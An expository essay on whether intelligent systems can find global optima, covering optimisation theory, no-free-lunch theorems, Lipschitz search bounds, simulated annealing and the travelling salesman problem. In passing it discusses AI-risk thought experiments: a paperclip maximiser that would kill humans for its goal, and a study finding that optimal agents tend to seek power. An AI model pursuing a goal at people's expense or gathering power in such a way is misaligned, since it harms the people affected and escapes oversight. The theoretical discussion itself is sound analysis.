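# Does Intelligence Imply the Ability to Find Global Optima?

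## The claim and the terms it uses

Optimisation is the search for the best member of a set of candidates, where a fixed rule determines which candidates are better. For example, a delivery firm wants the shortest route through its stops, and an engineer wants the lightest beam that will carry a certain load. In problems like these, a good candidate is often easy to find, but the best one may be far harder to find, and hard to recognise even after someone has found it.

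The distinction bears on artificial intelligence because people often describe a highly intelligent system as a powerful optimiser, and some arguments about the risks of AI reason as though such a system would choose the best plan there is for its goal. Whether intelligence implies that ability depends on how strongly one takes the claim, which comes in three versions:

- (a) The universal claim: an intelligent optimiser finds the best solution that exists, whatever the objective.
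- (b) The practical claim: it finds the best solution, or nearly the best, on the problems it meets in practice.
- (c) The relative claim: it never does worse than the best option that humans can think of.

The universal claim entails the practical and relative claims, but neither of those entails the other. A system that always comes within 1 per cent of the best possible score can still fail the relative claim if a person comes within half a per cent. A system that always matches or beats people satisfies the relative claim, but it fails the practical one on problems where both are far from the best solution.

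### Objective functions, search spaces and optima

An objective function gives every candidate a score, which the optimiser tries to minimise or maximise. The search space is the set of all candidates. For example, an optimiser might search the real numbers for the lowest value of f(x) = x⁴ − 2x² + 0.5x. The graph of f has two valleys with a ridge between them.

One simple way to search is to measure the slope at the current point, take a small step downhill and repeat. At x = 2 the score is 9 and the slope is 24.5. If each step is one hundredth of the slope, the search moves to 1.755, then to about 1.60, then to about 1.50. The steps keep getting shorter, and the search stops near x = 0.93, where the score is about −0.52. This point is a local optimum, which means a candidate that no small change improves.

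The other valley is deeper, with its floor near x = −1.06 and a score there of about −1.51. No real number scores lower, so this point is the global optimum (here a global minimum), the candidate that no other in the search space beats. The difference between the two valleys' scores, almost exactly 1, is the optimality gap of the search that started at 2. A search that started at 0 would have ended in the deeper valley, because 0 is on that side of the ridge, whose top is near 0.13. The slope is zero at both valley floors, so the stopping rule would end a search at either one.

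A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually leads to good candidates but offers no guarantee. An obvious one here is to run the downhill search from ten random starting points between −2 and 2 and keep the best result. It fails only if all ten starts are on the wrong side of the ridge, which happens about once in two thousand attempts. But this function has only two valleys, and one with millions would need many more starts.

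Even when the heuristic succeeds, it supplies no proof of success. Such a proof is a certificate of optimality: an argument, checkable without repeating the search, that nothing better exists. For this function a short one is available. Rounded to three decimals,

f(x) + 1.515 = (x + 1.057)² · (x² − 2.115x + 1.355).

The first factor is a square, so it cannot be negative. The second equals (x − 1.057)² + 0.236, so it is always positive. The score therefore never falls below −1.515, which anyone can check by multiplying out the brackets. If the search space is finite, scoring every candidate also finds the optimum and proves that it is optimal, but there may be too many candidates to score.

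### The optimiser as a time machine

Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* gives a vivid picture of the universal claim. Arbital is an online encyclopedia, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, wrote most of its articles on that subject. The article likens the paperclip maximiser, a stock thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to bring about as many paperclips as possible, to a time machine connected to an output channel, rather than a mind that broods over its options. The machine looks ahead to see how many paperclips would follow from each output the channel could carry, then emits the output with the highest number. In the vocabulary above, the possible outputs are the search space and the count of paperclips is the objective function. The machine scores every candidate with no effort and returns the global maximum.

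The time machine metaphor is meant to make people more likely to ask which future really contains the most paperclips. When they picture the paperclip maximiser as a mind, they tend to imagine talking it round, for instance by explaining that trade with humans would yield more paperclips than killing them. The metaphor is not an estimate of what an AI could do, since Arbital says explicitly that the time machine is strictly more powerful than any superintelligence with finite resources. The example is a 4096-bit encryption key, which the time machine would produce at once. An objective that gives one point for the right key and none for any other string has no slope to follow, and the number of possible strings has more than 1,200 digits.

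Another article on Arbital denies the universal claim, saying that superintelligences are presumably not infinitely fast or all-knowing, and cannot achieve every outcome that one can describe. It adds that their limits need not be low, comparing them to a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but is still too hot for a flame-retardant suit to protect against.

Formal work still uses the universal claim as an idealisation. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) models an optimiser as a procedure that shifts a probability distribution over states of the world towards states that the agent values. A number k represents optimising power. At k = 0 the distribution is unchanged, and as k grows without limit the expected value approaches the highest value of any state. The condition on the limit does not fix how much power it takes to come within a given distance of that maximum,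 so the definition allows an optimiser that improves extremely slowly.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* traces the trouble with such ideals to the usual definition of a perfectly rational agent, which requires the best conceivable way of turning observations into actions, whether or not any machine could carry it out. The paper instead proposes bounded optimality, which requires the best program that a particular machine can run. That program is optimal for the machine, but its choices on a given problem may still fall well short of the best choice that exists.

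An agent's inability to find the best action can change which positions are good for it. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), a mathematical study of agents that always act optimally, notes in an appendix that humans and other limited agents generally cannot compute optimal behaviour for arbitrary objectives. Its example is a position with 10^(10^10) available actions, where one action leads to one outcome, another leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. An agent that always finds the best action can choose among all three outcomes, but an agent that cannot locate the two special actions in practice has only the third. The limited agent may therefore be better off in a position that would be worse for an optimal agent.

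### Nearly optimal, on the problems that arise

The practical claim is weaker than the universal claim because it tolerates a small shortfall and covers fewer problems. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) makes the first change precise by defining an ε-optimiser as an agent whose expected future utility is never more than ε below the optimum, in any situation the agent could get into. Whether a system qualifies depends on the size of ε. The downhill search that stopped at 0.93 missed the best score by almost exactly 1, so it is within tolerance if ε is 1 but not if ε is 0.5. The claim that a system is "nearly optimal" therefore can't be tested until a tolerance is given.

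The restriction to problems that arise in practice matters just as much. Two essays on computational complexity, the study of how much work problems require, show why. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* points out that everyday tasks such as planning a holiday or organising an event are NP-hard, which means they are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Most experts believe that no fast general method exists for NP-hard problems. The essay argues that such problems will remain hard to solve efficiently, however capable AI becomes. People facing them put in some effort and accept a good enough result without knowing whether it was the best.

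*10 quick takes about AGI* takes the opposite view of what such results mean for AI. It argues that they place no practical limit on what an AI or a person can do, because they mainly concern deterministic methods that must handle every instance of a problem, and how those methods behave as the instances get larger.

The two essays conflict less than they seem to. A hardness result that covers all instances of a problem is evidence against the universal claim, which is also about all instances. It does not establish how hard next week's delivery routes are to optimize, which has to be measured.

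### Relative efficiency

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls the relative claim efficiency. An agent is efficient relative to an observer, within some domain, if it never makes an error that the observer could systematically predict. Epistemic efficiency concerns estimates. A superintelligence may not know the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but nobody should expect to predict that its estimate will be 10 per cent too high, because any reasoning that reveals the bias would be available to the superintelligence too. The closest familiar example is the price of heavily traded shares, which is often wrong but which hardly anyone can reliably correct.

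Instrumental efficiency concerns choices and makes the relative claim exact. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if its strategy does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy the observer can think of. The agent must therefore be able to think of any useful strategy the observer can, and must not choose a worse one. It need not examine the rest of the search space, so it may miss the best plan if no human would ever think of it.

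Even this weaker property, instrumental efficiency, is unknown outside very limited domains such as noughts and crosses, where perfect players exist, according to Arbital. When the article was written, chess programs were far stronger than any human, but a grandmaster with hours to think could still reasonably suspect one of a mistake. Efficiency is relative to the observer, so the same program counts as efficient for an ordinary player, who cannot find a better move by studying the board. Companies are not efficient by the article's account, because share prices often jump when a firm drops a policy that many investors had long known to be a mistake.

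In the comments beneath the article, a reader objected that very few arguments about superintelligence rest on epistemic efficiency. People usually have in mind systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, and the commenter saw no threshold, in either safety or economic value, at the point where a system becomes smarter in every way. Epistemic efficiency would be sufficient for many interesting effects but "not a necessary condition for almost anything". The respondent agreed with much of this, saying that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered", but still defended the concept as something to expect from enough cognitive power. It was also a compact answer to anyone who predicts that a very capable AI will pursue its goal by a method that a human can already see is inferior. These positions are consistent, because efficiency is a good ground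 for rejecting a prediction of obvious blunders, while an argument that an AI could be dangerous may need much less.

Another commenter on Arbital offered a proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at every task. The proof assumes that the superintelligence corrects any bias it knows of, and that it predicts its own remaining errors better than humans can. It would then already have predicted and removed any error that humans could predict. The proof depends almost entirely on the second assumption, which is close to the conclusion. Even if one accepts that assumption, the proof establishes only the relative claim, because humans can't predict that a superintelligence will miss a better plan if nobody has thought of that plan.

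### Optimisation power in bits

A system can fall short of the global optimum and still be formidable, and a measure that Yudkowsky proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) makes it possible to say by how much it outdoes chance. The measure needs a ranking of outcomes by preference and a way of counting them. One counts the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, divides by the number of all outcomes, and takes the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal:

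power in bits = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved).

The second-best of eight outcomes gives 2 bits, because two outcomes in eight are at least that good. Twenty bits correspond to a target of about one outcome in a million.

Suppose a searcher faces 2^100 possible plans and picks one that is among the best 1 in 2^40. It has shown 40 bits of power. A process that drew plans at random and scored a billion of them per second would need about 18 minutes, on average, to do as well. But 2^60 plans, more than a billion billion, are at least as good as the chosen one. Unless they all tie with it, the searcher has missed the global optimum. If a single plan is best, finding it takes 100 bits, and the random process would need about 40 trillion years on average.

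The same searcher can easily satisfy the relative claim. A group of people who considered a thousand random plans a day for a century would see about 2^25 plans, and the best would typically reach about 25 bits. People do not choose plans at random, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how large the gap can be between beating every human proposal and finding the best plan.

Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008), an earlier post, uses a Toyota Corolla to illustrate that something can be optimised without being optimal. Almost no arrangement of the car's atoms would be a vehicle at all, so its designers hit a very small target, but some possible vehicles would be faster, safer and more economical.

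The measure does not account for the distance between scores. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later review of such proposals, observes that a ranking gives the second-best of three outcomes the same credit whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The 2^60 better plans in the example might improve on the chosen one only slightly or by a factor of a thousand. The practical claim could therefore be true or false when the measure gives forty bits.

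The number of bits is also a poor guide to how hard the search was. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared a landscape with a single hill to one with many. If both are the same size and have the same number of points as high as the summit, reaching the top scores the same number of bits in each. But a climber who only walks uphill is certain to reach the top of the single hill and may get stuck on a lower one among the many. Yudkowsky replied that the measure was never meant to describe a space's structure relative to one search method, since one method may get stuck where another succeeds at once. Another commenter gave the extreme case of a string of ten million identical digits, all ones or all zeros, which scores 9,999,999 bits even though a few lines of code can produce it. A pleasant song encoded in a string of the same length scores fewer bits but is much harder to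 make.

Optimisation power also doesn't account for the resources used. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Optimization* noted that exhaustive search is usually the best algorithm if one ignores time, resources and the number of candidates scored. In the post, Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used, but conceded that nobody can calculate the power exactly for most real problems.

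## A function that can only be sampled

Suppose a searcher can learn about an objective function only by naming a candidate and receiving its score. Computer scientists call the source of the scores an oracle and the function a black box. An engineer who can judge a machine's settings only by running it is close to this position. The length of a search is the number of samples, meaning the scores the searcher asks for, and doesn't include the time spent thinking between them. This favours an intelligent searcher as much as possible, since it can reason for as long as it likes about where to look next.

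### The no free lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, worked out how much a clever choice of samples can gain in this setting. They assume that the search space and the set of possible scores are both finite, as they are on any digital computer. A search algorithm is any rule that takes the candidates sampled so far, with their scores, and names a candidate it has not yet sampled. Let P(d | f, m, a) be the probability that algorithm a sees the sequence of scores d in its first m samples of the function f. Then for any two algorithms a and b, and for every m and d,

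Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where both sums run over every possible function f from the search space to the set of scores. It follows that any measure of performance that depends only on the scores seen, such as the lowest score so far, has the same average over all functions whichever algorithm produced it.

The definition puts no limit on how the rule works. A superintelligence that thought for a year before each sample would count as a search algorithm, and so would a person with a notebook. The theorem also holds for rules that involve chance.

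Three candidates, A, B and C, are in a row, and each scores 0 or 1, with low scores being better. This allows eight possible functions, few enough to check by hand. One searcher, the sweeper, samples A, B and C in that order. The other, the jumper, also starts at A. If A scores 0, it moves to the neighbour B, and if A scores 1, it jumps to C. It then samples the remaining candidate.

| Scores of A, B, C | Scores the sweeper sees | Sweeper's samples to first 0 | Scores the jumper sees | Jumper's samples to first 0 |
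|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | none | 1, 1, 1 | none |

Each searcher gets each of the eight possible sequences exactly once. Over the seven functions that contain a 0, each searcher needs a total of 11 samples to find a 0, an average of about 1.57 per function. The jumper needs one fewer sample on one function and one more on another.

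Any other rule would give the same total. Finding that A scores 1 rules out four of the eight functions. Of the four that remain, two give B a 0 and two give it a 1, and the same is true of C. A's score therefore carries no information about B or C. The same even split occurs with any number of candidates and scores.

Igel and Toussaint give a formula for the average length of such a search in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. If n of the N candidates are optimal, and every arrangement of them is equally likely, any searcher that never repeats a sample needs (N + 1)/(n + 1) samples on average to find an optimal one. For a single best candidate among a million, that is about half a million samples.

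### The world does not contain all functions equally

The main objection to applying the theorem to the real world is that almost nobody faces a problem drawn at random from all possible functions. Most of those functions have no pattern, and the shortest description of one is a complete list of its scores. Later work makes this objection precise. Igel and Toussaint set out a sharper version of the theorem, in which searchers tie over a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if, for every function it contains, it also contains every function made by shuffling the same scores among the candidates. Only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets that can be formed from the eight functions above have this property, and the share falls towards zero very quickly as the search space grows.

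The condition fails under quite modest assumptions, such as a limit on how much neighbouring candidates can differ, or on the number of local minima. In the example, suppose the score can change at most once along the row, which excludes 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1. Now if A scores 1 and there is a 0 anywhere, C must score 0, so the jumper finds a 0 by going there next. On the five remaining functions that contain a 0, the jumper needs 7 samples in total and the sweeper needs 8. On the two excluded functions, the jumper needs 4 and the sweeper 3, which is why their totals were equal before.

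Wolpert accepts that the world is not uniform, but denies that this settles which searcher to use. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the uniform average as a tool for proving results, with no implication that all functions are equally common. If P(f) is the probability that the searcher faces the function f, the probability that it sees the scores d is

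Σ P(f) · P(d | f, m, a).

The first factor describes the problems and the second describes the searcher, so performance depends on how well the two match. The searcher needs some knowledge of the pattern in P(f), because if it knows only that P(f) is uneven, it could as easily pick a rule that fits badly as one that fits well. Wolpert's example is the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour of a set of cities. Many years of research on it have presumably produced methods matched to the cases that interest researchers.

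Even a good track record is evidence only under an assumption of this kind. Wolpert imagines two scientists who choose among the same set of learning methods. One picks the method that did best on data held back for testing, and the other picks the worst. Averaged over all possible functions, they do equally well on data they have not seen. No scientist would work like the second, but according to Wolpert, the assumption about the world that justifies the first scientist's choice is very hard to express mathematically.

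Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, consider the theorem as an objection to general intelligence, because intelligence is supposed to mean doing better than average on unfamiliar problems and no algorithm does better than average on all of them. They reply that intelligence can only apply to worlds with some regularities, so it only has to do well on the problems of those worlds. Building more assumptions into a searcher makes it more efficient on a narrower set of problems, but increases the risk that the assumptions are false for the problems it is used on.

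The reply is convincing, but accepting it means giving up the claim about every objective. The theorem still shows that a searcher has an advantage only when its rule matches the problem. How much a given regularity helps is a separate question, which has an exact answer for smoothness.

### How much smoothness helps

Suppose each candidate is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, which makes the search space a cube in n dimensions. Define the distance between two candidates as the largest difference in any one coordinate. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its value changes at most L times as fast as its input:

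|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · (distance from x to y).

The searcher knows L and wants a candidate whose score is within e of the minimum. Nesterov (2012) proves in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization* that the searcher needs about (L/2e)^n samples in the worst case.

The proof uses an imaginary adversary who answers 0 to every sample the searcher takes. Dividing each side of the cube into p equal parts gives p^n cells, each measuring 1/(2p) from centre to edge. If the searcher stops after fewer than p^n samples, at least one cell contains no sample. The adversary then produces a function that is 0 everywhere outside that cell and falls inside it, at slope L, to a minimum of −L/(2p) at the centre. This function stays within the limit on steepness and agrees with every answer so far. The searcher's best score is 0, so it has missed the minimum by L/(2p), which is more than e whenever p is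 less than L/(2e).

With L = 2 and e = 0.01, the ratio L/2e is 100. A search in one dimension needs about 100 samples, but a search in ten dimensions needs about 100^10, or 10^20. At a billion samples per second, the ten-dimensional search would take about 3,200 years, and each further dimension would multiply the time by 100.

An adversary who knows the searcher's fixed rule can place the dip in advance, by running the rule on the function that is 0 everywhere and choosing a cell that it misses. The argument also applies to random sampling. The proof in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) puts the dip in a cell that the searcher is likely to miss.

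No method can beat a plain grid in the worst case, because the grid achieves the bound. If the searcher samples the centre of every cell, some sample lies within 1/(2p) of the minimiser, so the best sampled value is within L/(2p) of the minimum. The survey *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization* (2020) derives the same rate and notes that a uniform grid attains it.

Knowing the slope as well as the score at each sample helps the searcher, if the slope cannot change too fast. *Constrained, Global Optimization of Functions with Lipschitz Continuous Gradients* (2020) cites a lower bound for this case in which the exponent is n/2 instead of n, where n is the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, making the error ten times smaller multiplies the number of samples by 10^5 instead of 10^10. The growth is still exponential in n.

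Many functions are much easier to search than the adversary's. If L is 2 and a sample scores 0.5 worse than the best so far, nothing within 0.25 of that sample can beat the best, so the searcher can ignore that region. The Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm uses L in this way to calculate the lowest score each point could still have, and samples where that value is lowest. Once no point could beat the best score by more than e, the samples and L together prove that the best score is within e of the optimum. This can happen early on a function with large regions of poor scores, but the adversary's function is flat nearly everywhere, so the searcher can rule out very little.

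The certificate requires knowing L. One can try to estimate L from the samples, but *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii-Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* (2020) finds a gap in the guarantees for such methods. In one case the bound is meaningless until the number of samples exceeds a quantity that depends on an unknown property of the function, so the searcher can't tell when the bound starts to apply.

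### When the searcher knows no limit on steepness

Lakshmanan (2024) argues in *Uncomputability of Global Optima for Nonconvex Functions in the Oracle Model* that no algorithm can compute the global minimum of a continuous function from samples alone, or even come within a chosen distance of it. This applies when the algorithm knows no bound on how fast the function varies, however much time it is allowed. The argument requires that the function be continuous on a closed and bounded region and that the oracle give its value to any finite precision the algorithm requests. The algorithm must also stop after a finite time and be right for every such function.

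The reason is again the hidden dip. Suppose every sample returns 0 and the algorithm eventually stops. It has taken only finitely many samples, so some continuous function is 0 at all of them and has a deep dip in a gap between them. With no limit on steepness, the dip can be as narrow and deep as necessary. Some steps of Lakshmanan's formal proof are loose, but this argument is enough for the conclusion.

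Sampling any continuous function on finer and finer grids still gives values that approach its minimum, but the searcher never learns when it is close enough to stop. Lakshmanan notes that knowing a Lipschitz constant makes the minimum computable again, and shows that a lower bound on the size of the valley around the minimum can help in a similar way.

The result applies only to searchers that rely entirely on samples. The polynomial x⁴ − 2x² + 0.5x had a short certificate because its formula was available. Lakshmanan extends the conclusion to neural network training, but in training the program that computes the objective can be inspected, and the functions that arise are a small subset of continuous functions. The theorem therefore cannot show that a particular network has an optimum that cannot be found.

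### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

Some popular heuristics provably converge to the global optimum. Simulated annealing is the best-known example. It starts from one candidate and repeatedly proposes a small random change. It always accepts an improvement, and it accepts a change that worsens the score by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T). The temperature T falls over time, so the search escapes local optima easily at first and later settles into one optimum.

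The proof requires the temperature to fall very slowly. The standard schedule sets it at step k to

T = c / ln(k + 1).

In 1988 Bruce Hajek proved that, for finite search spaces under mild conditions, this schedule makes the probability of being at a global minimum tend to 1 if and only if c is at least the depth of the deepest local minimum that is not global. The depth of a local minimum is the smallest climb needed to get from it to a lower score. The searcher doesn't normally know this depth.

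Under this schedule, halving the temperature roughly squares the number of steps required. At a billion steps per second, the temperature reaches c/20 after about half a second, c/40 after about seven and a half years, and c/80 after nearly two billion billion years. Practitioners therefore cool much faster, so Hajek's guarantee does not apply to their runs.

Simulated annealing's convergence guarantee would be little evidence of its quality even if practitioners could run it long enough for the guarantee to apply. According to course notes on Purdue University's *Global Optimization & Meta-heuristics* page, uniform random search also finds the optimum given infinite time. In a finite search space, scoring every candidate once has a stronger guarantee, because it is certain to finish. Simulated annealing and related methods, such as genetic algorithms, may still find good candidates quickly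 on problems that suit them. The evidence for that has to come from trials on those problems, since the convergence theorem would hold even for a useless method.

### Replacing smoothness with another assumption

In *Stochastic global optimization of continuous functions via random walks on Grassmannians*, Gupta, Miller and colleagues (2026) try to give a finite guarantee without assuming any limit on the function's steepness. Their method reduces a search in many dimensions to a series of searches in a few. At each step, it draws several random low-dimensional slices of the search space, all passing through the current candidate. A separate solver finds the function's lowest point on each slice, and the method moves to the lowest of these points.

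The guarantee depends on a number called the gap parameter, which measures how much the lowest scores of different slices vary, relative to their full range. If nearly all slices have the same lowest score, the parameter is close to zero. With a gap parameter of 0.1, each successful step removes at least 7 per cent of the remaining distance between the current score and the minimum. About 63 steps, with roughly a thousand slices each, would give at least an even chance of reducing that distance to a hundredth, if the first step goes well and the solver finds the true minimum of every slice.

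This calculation is consistent with the Lipschitz bound even though it does not include the number of dimensions, because the difficulty is reflected in the gap parameter instead. On the adversary's function, nearly every slice misses the dip and has a lowest score of 0, so the parameter is close to zero and almost nothing is guaranteed. Gupta and colleagues leave open how to prove that the parameter is positive for a given function. They also suggest that overlooking narrow dips could be an advantage, for example when someone has tampered with training data to create a deceptively low score.

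They tested the method by spreading electrically charged points over a sphere to minimize their energy, a problem with a great many local minima. For 120 points on the sphere in four dimensions, where the optimum is known, 1.9 per cent of 1,000 trials ended in a local minimum that was not global. An earlier method had failed in 6.8 per cent of 200,000 trials. Each new trial ran for 24 hours, and the researchers claim no advantage in speed, so extra computing may explain part of the improvement. The result shows that this problem's structure suits random slices well, though nobody has calculated its gap parameter.

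### Quantum search and cryptographic hashes

A quantum computer can use fewer samples because it can question the oracle about many candidates in superposition. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm finds a single marked candidate among N with about 0.8 × √N questions, and later algorithms that search for a minimum achieve a similar saving. Theorists have proved that no quantum method can improve on the square root by more than a constant factor when the candidates have no structure. A search through 10^20 cells would therefore take on the order of 10^10 questions. But in 20 dimensions the same Lipschitz problem has 10^40 cells, and a quantum search would again need about 10^20 questions.

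Inverting a cryptographic hash is one of the few practical problems nearly as featureless as these theorems allow. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns an input of almost any length into a string of 256 bits. Computing the output is quick, but inverting the function means finding an input that produces a given output. Changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the output in a way that looks random, so an input whose output nearly matches the target gives no clue about which input to try next. Trying random inputs would take about 2^256 attempts. Grover's algorithm would still need about 2^128 hash evaluations, which would take about 10^22 years at a billion per second.

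The SHA-256 algorithm is public, so this is not strictly a black box. A searcher could study the algorithm for a shortcut, and nobody has proved that none exists. But cryptographers have looked for more than twenty years and have published no attack on the full function that comes close to being practical. A more intelligent searcher might find a regularity they missed, but if there is none, it would have no advantage over trial and error.

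The same hash is much easier to attack when the input is a password that a person chose. Attackers first try common words, names and dates, with the usual character substitutions, and often succeed within seconds. This works because they know a lot about how people choose passwords, and it requires no special knowledge of SHA-256.

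## The travelling salesman problem

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour that visits each of n cities once and returns to the start. The searcher knows every distance from the beginning and can find the length of any tour by addition, but the optimum is still hard to find because the number of tours grows so quickly with n.

A salesman who starts from a fixed home city can visit the other n − 1 cities in (n − 1)! orders. This counts each tour twice, once in each direction, so there are (n − 1)!/2 different tours. Ten cities have 181,440 tours, and twenty have about 6 × 10^16.

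In 1962 Richard Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, published a way to find the shortest tour without checking every tour. Suppose two partial routes leave home, pass through the same set of cities in different orders, and end at the same city. Any way of finishing one route also finishes the other and adds the same distance, so the longer route cannot be part of the shortest tour. The method therefore keeps only the shortest partial route for each set of cities and each last city, and extends these routes one city at a time. There are about 2^n sets, up to n last cities for each set, and up to n ways to extend each route, which makes about n² · 2^n steps. The times below are for a computer that handles a billion tours or steps per second.

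| Cities | Tours | Time to score every tour | Held–Karp steps | Time for Held–Karp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | under a millisecond | 10^5 | under a millisecond |
| 20 | 6 × 10^16 | 2 years | 4 × 10^8 | 0.4 seconds |
| 30 | 4 × 10^30 | 10^14 years | 10^12 | 16 minutes |
| 50 | 3 × 10^62 | 10^46 years | 3 × 10^18 | 89 years |

This reduction in work depends on knowing that a tour's length is a sum of separate distances, so a searcher that can only sample tours couldn't achieve it. Each extra city still more than doubles the work, so the method is impractical for a hundred cities.

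### What NP-hardness rules out

Karp's 1972 work implies that the travelling salesman problem is NP-hard. Unless every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly (P = NP), no algorithm finds the shortest tour for every instance, meaning every list of cities and distances, in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n, such as n³. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ. If they do, the limit applies to AIs as much as to people, but it doesn't rule out solving particular instances quickly.

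It concerns the worst case, so an algorithm that is slow on one instance in a billion and fast on all the others still counts as slow. It also concerns exact answers, and by itself implies nothing about finding tours that are 1 per cent too long. Finally, it concerns how the number of steps grows with the number of cities, not how many steps a particular number of cities requires. An algorithm that took 1.0001^n steps would count as exponential but need only about 22,000 steps for 100,000 cities. One that took n^100 steps would meet the theorists' definition of fast but need 10^100 steps for ten cities, far too many to be practical.

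### Guarantees of coming close

How much it helps to accept a slightly longer tour depends on the distances. They may be arbitrary numbers, as with air fares, where a direct flight can cost more than two connecting ones. In that case, no fast algorithm can guarantee a tour within any fixed multiple of the optimum unless P = NP.

The proof starts from another hard problem, which is to decide whether a round trip by road can visit each of n towns exactly once when only some pairs of towns have a road between them. It then sets the price of travel between two towns at 1 if a road joins them and 1,000n if not. If the round trip exists, the cheapest tour costs n. If not, every tour uses at least one link priced at 1,000n and costs more than 1,000n in total. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 1,000 of the optimum would therefore reveal whether the round trip exists, and so solve the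 hard problem. The same argument works for any other factor.

Ordinary distances are easier because they obey the triangle inequality: going straight from one city to another is never longer than going through a third. A computer can therefore quickly find a tour at most twice as long as the best one. It starts with the shortest network of links that connects all the cities. This network is no longer than the best tour, because removing one link from the best tour also leaves a network that connects them. Walking round the network uses each link twice, and skipping the cities already visited turns the walk into a tour without making it longer. In the 1970s Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently reduced the factor from 2 to 1.5, and later work has lowered it only by a minute amount.

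Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a tour within a factor of 123/122 of the optimum, or about 0.8 per cent above it, for every instance that obeys the triangle inequality (Hougardy and Zhong, 2018, *Hard to Solve Instances of the Euclidean Traveling Salesman Problem*). This limit does not apply to points in a plane with straight-line distances. Finding the exact optimum is still NP-hard in that case, but for any tolerance above zero there is an algorithm that meets it on every instance, in a time that grows as a fixed power of the number of cities. The time rises steeply as the tolerance shrinks, so these algorithms matter more in theory than in practice.

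An optimiser can therefore be guaranteed to get nearly the best score on a flat map, even in the worst case, but for arbitrary prices this guarantee would require P = NP. Both problems are NP-hard, so knowing that a problem is NP-hard is not enough to tell whether near-optimal solutions are feasible to find.

### Improving a tour by exchanging links

People who need good tours mostly use heuristics that repeatedly improve an existing tour. The simplest change is to remove two links and reconnect the pieces the other way. For example, a tour of the corners of a unit square that uses both diagonals is about 4.83 long. Replacing the diagonals with the two unused sides reduces it to 4. When no exchange of two links helps, the search has reached a local optimum, although exchanging three links might still shorten the tour. Allowing larger exchanges lets the search escape more local optima but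 takes longer, since a tour of 1,000 cities has about half a million pairs of links and 166 million triples.

Shen Lin and Brian Kernighan published a heuristic in 1973 that lets the size of the exchange vary. In outline, it works like this:

1. Remove the link between a city A and its neighbour B.
2. Add a link from B to some city C, shorter than the link just removed.
3. Remove one of C's old links, to a neighbour D, chosen so that joining D to A would complete a tour. Record the length of that tour.
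4. Continue from D in the same way as from B, for as long as the links removed are longer in total than the links added.
5. When the chain can go no further, adopt the shortest tour recorded if it beats the original. Otherwise start again from another link.

The condition in step 4 cuts off most chains early, but it need not exclude any chain that would shorten the tour. If the gains and losses around a closed chain have a positive sum, the running total stays positive from at least one starting point.

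The program LKH, by the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun, is a much stronger version of this method. It considers larger basic exchanges and tries only a few promising links at each city. Helsgaun also merges the results of many runs. Like other heuristics, LKH does not prove that its final tour is the shortest.

### Proving that no shorter tour exists

Proving that a tour is optimal requires a lower bound, a length that no tour can be shorter than. Linear programming, which minimises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints, can supply one. The program gives each link between cities a value from 0 to 1 and minimises the sum of the links' lengths multiplied by their values. In a real tour, the links used have the value 1 and all others have 0, so the values of the links at each city add up to 2. The linear program keeps that constraint but also allows fractions, which makes it much easier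 to solve. Every tour is still among the candidates, so the minimum cannot be longer than the shortest tour.

The first bound is often poor. For example, six cities might lie at the corners of two equilateral triangles with sides of length 1. The triangles are mirror images, and their facing sides are 10 apart. The linear program gives the value 1 to the six sides of the triangles and finds a minimum of 6, but this solution is two separate loops.

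A further rule excludes it. For any group that leaves out some of the cities, the values of the links leaving the group must add up to at least 2, because a tour has to go out and come back. Mathematicians call an added rule of this kind a cutting plane. This one is enough to prove the true minimum. The link values add up to 6 and every link has a length of at least 1, so the total length is at least 6. The links between the triangles have a combined value of at least 2, and each is at least 9 longer than the minimum link length of 1, which adds at least 18. No tour can therefore be shorter than 24. A tour that uses two sides of each triangle and crosses the gap twice has exactly that length, so it is the global optimum.

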